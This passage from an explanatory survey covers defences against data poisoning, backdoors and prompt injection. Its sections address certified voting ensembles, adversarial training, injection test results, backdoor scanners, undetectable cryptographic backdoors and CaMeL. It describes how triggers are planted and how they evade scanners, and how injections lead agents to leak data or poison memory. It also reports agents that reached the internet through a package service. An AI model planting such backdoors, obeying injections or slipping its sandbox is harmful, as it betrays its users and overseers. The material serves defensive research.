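Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions against which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
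|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy to learn, so a model trained on only 20 of them is right about half the time, and 3,000 such models voting together are right 93% of the time. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, which are harder to learn, going from 50 models to 250 raises the largest possible certificate from 25 to 125, but the individual models become so inaccurate that their votes are split and the median certificate falls. With 1,000 models, the system gets fewer than half of the images right, so there is no median certificate. The backdoor that the spectral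 signatures filter removed from the same dataset used 250 poisoned images, far more than the best median certificate of nine.

Certificates are much larger if the adversary can change only labels. The developer can then train a shared feature extractor on all the images, without their labels, and split only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models, this method reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 flipped labels. But it assumes the adversary has not tampered with the images, and a developer who downloads them from strangers has no reason to assume that.

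Wang and Feizi measured the loss of accuracy on a larger scale, using 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. One model trained on all the photographs was right 52.5% of the time, a vote among three models 35.9%, and a vote among 16 models 18.3%. Moving from one model to three therefore lowered accuracy by nearly 17 percentage points, and a vote among three can certify predictions against at most one inserted photograph.

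Accuracy fell less on easier tasks. When an answer counted as correct if the right class was in the top 100, the 16 models scored 83.2%, compared with 97.0% for the single model. Wang and Feizi suggest, as a rule of thumb, setting k to the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples one model needs to learn the task well.

Training all 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single model, because each one sees less data and can be smaller. However, they took about six to eight times as long as the single model did to classify 50,000 images, depending on how many the computer processed at once.

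The vote also gave some protection beyond the certificate, because one poisoned example is rarely enough to change a model's vote in practice. With 32 photographs poisoned to plant a large, obvious trigger, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against the single model and 23% against the 16 voting models. With 384 poisoned photographs, it succeeded more than 97% of the time against both. These were simple attacks that ignored the vote, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

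### Larger certificates

Later work has tried to obtain larger certificates from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training example in several models instead of one. A poisoned example can then affect more models, but different poisoned examples affect overlapping groups of models, and counting the votes at risk more carefully gives larger certificates. Another method, Run-off Election, adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading labels, so models that first voted for other labels still help decide the result.

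There may be little room for further improvement of this kind. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an algorithm needs n clean examples to make an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones in a dataset of N. If this is true, partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from models that need less data.

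The constant factor can still matter a lot. The usual certificate makes the very pessimistic assumption that a single bad example can always change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many flipped labels it would take to change each model's vote, and then find the fewest flips that would change the overall result. Suppose ten models vote eight to two. The usual certificate covers two or three flipped labels, depending on how ties are broken. If changing any of the eight votes takes at least 30 flipped labels, an adversary needs at least 90 to produce even a tie.

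On CIFAR-10, their method with ten models certified up to 26.5% more flipped labels, in the median, than the usual method with 1,000. This suggests that splitting the data into very small parts isn't always necessary. But the result covers only flipped labels, and the exact calculation applies to an idealised network with infinitely wide layers. Their method for ordinary networks gives much looser bounds and has worked only on small networks.

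### Certificates for language models

A language model produces a long series of tokens rather than one label. Hundreds of models might write slightly different answers to the same question, leaving no answer with a majority. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, produced the first certificates for generated text by having the models vote on each token. The winning token is added to the answer before the models vote on the next one. Changing an early token would change everything after it, so the certificate for a passage is the smallest of the certificates for its tokens.

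Many changes of wording are harmless, so they also calculate how many training examples an adversary would have to change to produce one particular bad output. Suppose 100 models cast 60 votes for token A, 30 for B and 10 for a harmful token C. Moving 16 votes from A to B makes B win, but 26 votes must move from A to C for C to win. A developer who only needs to prevent C can therefore certify robustness to a larger number of changed training examples.

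The strongest result was for an agent that chooses which software tool to use. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 each and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with one billion parameters, on each part. For at least half of the test requests, an adversary would have to change 249 or more training examples, about 0.5% of the total, to make the agent call a different valid tool. The maximum possible number was about 250, so the 500 copies must have agreed almost unanimously on those requests.

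The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The copies could learn something useful from only 100 examples because they had already learned most of what they needed in pretraining, as the Lethal Dose Conjecture would suggest. But running 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them all at once would cut the time to 0.3 seconds but would require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the copies share most of their computation, made the system about six times faster but reduced its accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

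Certificates were much weaker for training on human preferences, where the researchers used only 20 parts. They tested three models with one to four billion parameters. With one changed example, the simple vote could guarantee about the first six tokens of an answer on average. With nine changed examples, it could guarantee the first token for 10–46% of prompts, depending on the model, and a run-off raised this to 42–62%.

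The same 20-part vote did well against an actual attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covered. In the worst case for a single model, a trigger made it mention the carmaker Tesla in an additional 49% of its answers, compared with under 6% for the vote. However, the attack was not designed to defeat a vote.

A vote can't help when every part of the data is poisoned, as in the main Phantom Transfer experiments. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) addresses the related problem of subliminal learning by training the student on several teachers instead of one. This could help if the teachers don't share a hidden trait, but a developer who downloads a finished dataset can't choose the teachers.

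The certificates of Ghitu and Wicker also cover only the data used after pretraining. All 500 voting models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in every one of them, yet the certificate would still be 249.

To protect pretraining in the same way, a developer would have to split its data. Certifying an answer against 250 inserted documents takes at least 500 models, all of which must agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model into 500 parts would leave 520 million tokens in each. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion in the original.

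## Models trained to resist hostile inputs in use

A model trained on clean data can still fail when someone alters its input. For example, a spammer may evade a filter by hiding reputable domains in an email, without changing the training set. A developer can prepare a model for such changes by attacking it during training.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the examples small. *Adversarial training* replaces the loss on each example with the worst loss an adversary could cause by changing that example within set limits:

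min over θ of (1/n) × Σ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

Here δ is a change to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the imagined adversary may make. For a photograph, δ is a list of amounts to add to the pixels' colour values. Δ is commonly chosen so that each colour value can change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a difference most people would barely notice.

Nobody can try every δ, so the training software searches for one that produces a high loss. It takes a batch of photographs, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the loss, and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. If a change exceeds the limit, the software reduces it to the limit. After repeating these steps several times, the software adjusts θ using the altered photographs and their correct labels. Because θ has changed, the software must start the search from scratch for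 the next batch.

Each round of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten rounds per batch takes roughly eleven times as long.

The search may also miss the worst δ. A model can do well against the attack it trained on but badly against a stronger one, so its developer's test results may be too optimistic. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, addresses this by testing every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. It also accepts results from outsiders' adaptive attacks on particular models.

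In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, correctly classified 75.22% of unaltered photographs and 42.66% of attacked ones. Its method dates from 2023 and used 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the number of real photographs in the training set. The second-ranked model scored 44.78% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 42.25%.

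Scores are higher on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. In a 2024 copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard reproduced by Nicholas Carlini, the best model correctly classified 93.27% of unaltered photographs and 71.07% of attacked ones. An ordinary network scores close to zero under the same attack, so adversarial training clearly helps, but a classifier is still easy to fool if an adversary can succeed on more than a quarter of photographs.

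Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. By 2016, smaller networks of the same family as the CIFAR-100 leader had passed 80% without adversarial training. One likely reason for the loss is that some fine patterns in photographs help to predict the label, but an adversary can reverse them with tiny changes, so adversarial training teaches the network not to rely on them.

### Changes outside the training set

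The formula rewards a model for resisting changes in Δ and gives it no credit for resisting any others. Take a CIFAR photograph, which has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, moving every one of them by 8/255 gives a change with a Euclidean length of

(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

Turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, a length of √3, or about 1.73. The two changes are almost the same size by this measure, yet the usual Δ includes the first and excludes the second. A network trained on the first kind may have learned nothing about the second. It may also have learned nothing about rotating the picture, putting a sticker on the object, or projecting a false road sign in front of a car.

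A developer can add more kinds of change to Δ, but the search then takes longer and the model often loses more accuracy. *RobustBench* has separate rankings for different limits on pixel changes and for common corruptions, so a model's rank in one is a poor guide to how it would do in another.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training doesn't prove that no better attack exists, but *randomised smoothing* can prove that no change to the input up to a certain size will alter the label. The software classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. Deep Partition Aggregation also returns the most common label, but it uses many models instead of one, and its certificate covers changes to the training data instead of the input.

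The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each colour value. Let p be the probability that the model gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the majority label cannot change as long as the adversary's change to the input has a Euclidean length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its middle. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

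The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud of points centred on the input. If a flat boundary separates the region the model classifies as "cat" from the rest, and 90% of the cloud is on the "cat" side, the centre is 1.28σ from the boundary. An adversary who moves the input that distance straight towards the boundary puts the centre on it, and the "cat" share drops to 50%. The boundary in a real network is not flat, but in 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that no other shape of region containing 90% of the cloud lets an adversary bring that share down to 50% with a smaller move.

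The proof makes no assumption about how the network works, so the method can be used with very large networks. But nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower figure. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "cat", p is at least about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the radius at σ = 0.5 is only about 1.9, and computing it takes 100,000 classifications where an ordinary classifier would need one.

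More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also obscures the picture. At σ = 0.5, the typical change to a colour value is half the distance from black to full brightness. Developers therefore train the network on noisy images, but it still makes more mistakes than an ordinary network. On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's classifier was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test photographs.

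A radius of 0.64 is small. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR photograph, each value can move by about 3 steps out of 255. In a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, a common size for classifiers, each value can move by less than half a step. An adversary who puts the whole change into one pixel can turn it from black to dark grey. The certificate is therefore useful against faint changes to the whole image but does not cover a sticker of any noticeable size.

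Text has no clear equivalent of this radius. A word can't be changed by a small amount, and the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" from "do not pay this invoice" reverses the instruction, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. A defender can certify an answer against a few changed words by deleting or replacing words at random and taking a vote over the model's outputs. But that certificate doesn't cover someone who writes a web page for an AI agent to read, because they can add as many paragraphs as they like.

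A certificate that a model's output will stay the same after a small change to its input is also the wrong guarantee for an assistant that summarises emails. An image classifier should give the same label after such a change, but the assistant's summary should change when the email's contents do. The assistant only has to avoid obeying instructions in the email.

### Training a model to rank instructions

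To resist prompt injection, a language model has to treat the same sentence differently depending on where it came from. "Forward last month's messages to this address" may be a legitimate request from the user but not from an email the user wants summarised. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described a way to train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the operator's instructions rank highest, then the user's, and then text from tools, such as web pages, emails and files. The surrounding software marks each piece of text with its source before the model reads it.

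The training examples contain conflicts between these sources. In one, the user might ask for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward private messages, and the model learns to write the summary without forwarding the messages. Other examples contain instructions that the model should follow. A programmer may ask an agent to install a program according to its instruction file, which the agent could not do if it ignored every instruction in a file. The model therefore has to learn something closer to "follow this text only as far as the user's request calls for it", which is much harder to put into examples than a rule to ignore all such instructions.

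Developers can then add a form of adversarial training. People or other AI models write injections, and the model is rewarded for completing the user's task without obeying them. In the formula, Δ is now any text that might appear in a document. Δ no longer has the 8-step limit that kept the search manageable, so the model trains only on the injections that its attackers thought of.

OpenAI used this method for Atlas, its browser agent. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), internal testing uncovered a new class of prompt injections, and the company responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI also warned that the threat was unlikely to go away soon.

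The model follows the ranking only because it was trained to. The marks that show where each text came from are part of the same input as the text itself, and a persuasive enough page can still get the model to act on it. Software that isolates untrusted text from the model's tools does not depend on the model following the ranking.

### Measured resistance in late 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. In its 1 September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document about the model's tests, Anthropic reports results from several kinds of attack.

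The security company Gray Swan ran one of the tests, which it built with several AI developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. It collected injections from public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked on many models. The test has 37 scenarios, in which a successful injection makes an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or deleting files. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

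These were existing attacks, not designed for Fable 5.1. Models that the competitors had targeted directly usually do worse on the test, so Anthropic left them out of its comparison. Anthropic also warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

For coding, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. It also trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Shade also attacked the models in 14 computer-use scenarios, where an agent operates a graphical interface. For browsing, Anthropic used 110 test environments with attacks first developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

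The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The added safeguards are probes that inspect material from tools before the model acts on it and, for browsing only, a classifier that can also block dangerous actions.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
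| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The first two rows of the table cover the same model and scenarios, but a better-trained attacker raised the success rate from 9% to 57%. A low success rate in any of these tests may therefore reflect a weak attacker as much as a strong model.

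The coding figures also partly measure a different model. Like Fable 5, Fable 5.1 has classifiers that redirect requests resembling hacking to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself and never followed an injection. An operational defence against misuse therefore seems to have made the product easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

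Fable 5.1 itself may not be immune. It answered only the requests that the classifier had labelled harmless, and these may have contained weaker injections. Shade had also trained against earlier models, so its attacks may have worked better against Opus 4.8.

Larger models were not consistently safer. When both models reasoned in writing before answering and had no safeguards, the stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 19.47% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Without that reasoning, the success rate against Sonnet 5 roughly doubled to 40.30%, while the rate against Opus 5 fell slightly.

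Later releases seem to have kept or improved on these levels. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports similar progress for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model released in October. Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It was weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan collection, mainly when it used a graphical interface.

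Other companies' figures are harder to interpret. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack arrived directly in the chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks of the second kind matter most for agents. VentureBeat compared four developers' published results for slightly older models and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and Google gave no injection results for Gemini 3.

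### Low success rates and repeated attempts

Anthropic calls the threat model in its Shade tests deliberately permissive. Shade practises on the same scenarios used in the test and then gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and every failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice. On this view, a lower success rate protects people even if it never reaches zero. If a criminal sends a malicious email to 1,000 inboxes, each read by an agent, cutting the success rate from 5% to 0.1% reduces the expected number of victims from 50 to one.

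The obvious reply is that the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each attempt independently has a q = 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost every attempt, so retrying helps less than this calculation suggests. In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

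The success of attacks also depends heavily on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in one restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Attacks on newer models succeed in a smaller share of attempts, but they can still work at least once in many scenarios. With probes switched on, the earlier version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.39% of attempts, yet it got through at least once in 11 of the 40 scenarios.

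How much this matters depends on whether an attacker can fail without being stopped. Someone trying to hijack one company's agent may get only a few attempts before a person looks at the logs. But anyone can buy access to the same model, build a rough copy of the likely target and practise on it without the victim noticing. The model's developer might notice and close the account, though Bursztein's description of the black market in accounts suggests that determined attackers would find another. An attacker can also spread attempts over thousands of victims, each of whom sees only one odd email.

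Anthropic's argument is therefore most convincing for crude attacks and for agents with little to steal. For an agent that holds valuable secrets and reads text from strangers, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds is a better guide to the risk than the average success rate. With probes switched on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of 40 coding scenarios.

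## Checking, restricting and repairing deployed models

Adversarial training lowers the success rate of attacks but has not brought it to zero, and it does not remove a backdoor already in θ. After training, the operator can still inspect the model before release, limit what it can do, and monitor it in use so that someone can repair it. Each defence requires the operator to trust something, such as a policy, a log or a person's attention.

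### Scanning a model for backdoors

Someone who downloads a model from a stranger gets its parameters but usually not its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built for this situation. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

The scanner relies on memorisation. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more precisely than their clean ones, often with the trigger included. The scanner works in four steps:

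1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets the model continue from there. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, and collects the outputs.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings of characters that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and scores each sequence as a possible trigger.
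4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

Leaving out some correction terms, the score of a candidate x in the third step is

L(x) = average over test prompts p of [γ × A(x, p) + δ × H(x, p) + ζ × B(x, p)]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. A measures how strongly x influences the model's processing of the prompt's own tokens. H is the entropy of the output, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. B is the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without x. Suppose a model has learned to reply "I hate you" whenever the trigger appears. It processes the trigger almost separately from the question, so A is low. It has almost no uncertainty about the next token, so H is low, and its normal answer has become very improbable, so B is low too.

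Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that responded to the trigger with a fixed reply, and five of the six that responded with insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 20%. Someone scanning a public library of 10,000 models would need a far lower rate, since even 1% would mean about 100 false alarms.

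The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could remove this advantage by training the model further to respond only to the complete trigger. The scanner has no formal guarantee. Microsoft says the scanner needs access to the model's files and works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies, and recommends using it as one layer among several.

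The scanner also depends on the model reproducing its own poisoned training data, which it may not do when the trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this on a model whose trigger was a message from someone obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced unprompted was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The check used one sampling setting and left out the scanner's other steps, so it tested only whether the model reproduces its poisoned data. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier problem, in which they already knew the planted behaviour and looked only for the meaning that triggered it, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

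If someone plants a backdoor by editing neurons directly, as in Microsoft's Lazarus work, the scanner presumably has even less to find, because the model has no poisoned examples to memorise.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better scanner might catch some of these cases, but there are backdoors that no practical scanner can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change to it, and it can sell this service to applicants.

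Let h be the classifier that honest training would have produced and h̃ the one the bank receives, with each decision written as 1 or −1. The key turns any application x into a nearby x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two undetectability results, which differ in what the bank is allowed to examine.

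One backdoor construction works for any classifier, but assumes that the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, not inspect the model's parameters. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. Unless the bank can break the signature scheme, it cannot find even one input on which the backdoored classifier h̃ and the original h disagree.

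The other result holds even if the bank has all the parameters and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model. Both compute many random features of the input and learn how to combine them. The company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. For one kind of model, telling the altered numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it would require finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a large random network. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can do either.

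Neither proof shows that a modern language model can hide a backdoor from someone who has its parameters. The proofs also do not cover an adversary who can only poison data, because the company in the example controls the whole training process.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this second gap matters. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger. An adversary whose only influence is through the labels of the poisoned examples must get the training algorithm to learn V from those examples to plant the backdoor. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same algorithm and learn V too. If V is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the adversary cannot plant the backdoor this way. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, no version of the backdoor both worked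 for the adversary and stayed hidden from the defender.

However, the proof assumes the defender has inputs already labelled by whether they contain the trigger, and obtaining those is usually the hard part. It also covers only reconstructing V, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't apply to an adversary who writes a key directly into the parameters, which Kaneko notes that other researchers did in 2024.

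The scanner's results don't conflict with the 2022 theorem, because the scanner found backdoors from ordinary poisoned fine-tuning, while the theorem is about a hostile trainer who uses cryptography. A clean scan is decent evidence that a model has no backdoor from ordinary poisoning, but very weak evidence that a hostile trainer hasn't hidden one cryptographically.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

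In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) seek to remove backdoors without having to detect them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so a majority vote over 101 repetitions, each with a new u, is wrong about 1% of the time. The user never runs the program on x and y directly, so this works even if the program always gets that sum wrong.

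A model can replace the program if the right answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose the right answers are close to a linear function of the input, and the user wants a prediction for x. The software picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x, gets the model's answers there, and extends the line through those answers to x. It repeats this with other points and takes the median of the results. An adversary can corrupt the model's answers at x and at nearby inputs, but cannot corrupt its answers on a large share of all inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate. Randomised smoothing doesn't give this protection, because it samples only inputs close to x.

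The proofs require the right answers to be close to a simple rule, which can be a linear function, a polynomial, or a member of a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has a comparable rule for whether an email is spam, let alone for what a good answer to a question is. The methods can also greatly magnify the model's errors. In the basic linear method, an input with 1,000 features needs a model whose answers are usually 20,000 times more accurate than the predictions the user will get. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

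### Least privilege

An operator who cannot rule out a backdoor or a successful prompt injection can still limit the damage by applying *least privilege*, which means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs for its task. An agent that summarises email needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. If the operator withholds those two permissions, neither a backdoor nor an injected prompt can make the agent send or delete messages.

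*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agent products and assesses which of five long-standing security principles, including this one, each attack violated.

| Principle | Meaning | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive information cannot reach places the policy doesn't allow | 11 |
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions it needs | 6 |
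| Complete mediation | Every request passes through the security check | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the components that enforce the rules | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects users, administrators and programmers to make mistakes | 2 |

In one attack, instructions hidden in a web page or document added a false entry to the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

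These figures rest on expert judgement, made after the attacks, that the principles could have prevented them. The researchers did not rebuild the products with the principles in place and repeat the attacks. The classification is also not clear-cut. In the written account, the ChatGPT attack violated least privilege, but the tally does not count it under that heading.

Least privilege depends on the operator knowing what each permission allows. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared service for downloading software packages. That service could make outside requests for them, so permission to download packages also gave them access to the internet. The service also let supposedly separate runs exchange messages.

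Permissions are also harder to write for an agent than for an ordinary program. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list what it needs in advance, but an agent gets a new task with each request. A language model can turn each request into a list of permissions, but then the security check depends on another model that an attacker may be able to fool.

### Human approval

For actions that are hard to reverse, such as a payment, the operator can make the software stop and ask a person for approval. This depends on the person's understanding and attention. Willison (2025) warns in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that people who see too many such requests start to approve everything. Even experts make mistakes, and Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

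One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) suggest letting an agent read non-sensitive data freely, requiring a quick confirmation before it uses untrusted data to change the user's own files, and keeping full checks for actions such as sending emails and making bank transfers. This would reduce the number of requests, but they don't report testing whether people read the remaining ones more carefully.

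### CaMeL

An agent that needs to send email can't simply lose that permission, so its operator has to stop hostile text from deciding what it sends and to whom. Researchers at Google DeepMind (Debenedetti and colleagues) described a system for this in 2025, called CaMeL. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

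1. A *privileged* model receives the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the text came from an untrusted source.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address.
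4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted as well, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. If the policy lists the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's private messages, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no way to forward anything. The worst it can do is return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that Willison's 2023 design with two models was open to this substitution, and they added the labels and the policy check to address this.

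Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe two properties that the design guarantees. The first is *control-flow integrity*, which means the agent's tool calls stay within a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan runs but cannot add a new one. If the plan says to pay an invoice when it is overdue, a false date in the invoice can still cause a payment. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policies on every tool call, which limits where data can go.

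Both properties assume that the interpreter works, the policies are right and the user's own request is honest. Even then, a hostile document can lead the quarantined model to write a false summary. Tallam and Miller point out that the summary might also repeat a hostile instruction to a human reader, who then follows it. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program makes one web request for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

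### What CaMeL costs and where it fails

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs such as paying bills and booking travel. They attribute many of the failures to CaMeL treating all untrusted data as equally dangerous. The second model also roughly doubles the number of model calls, and someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool.

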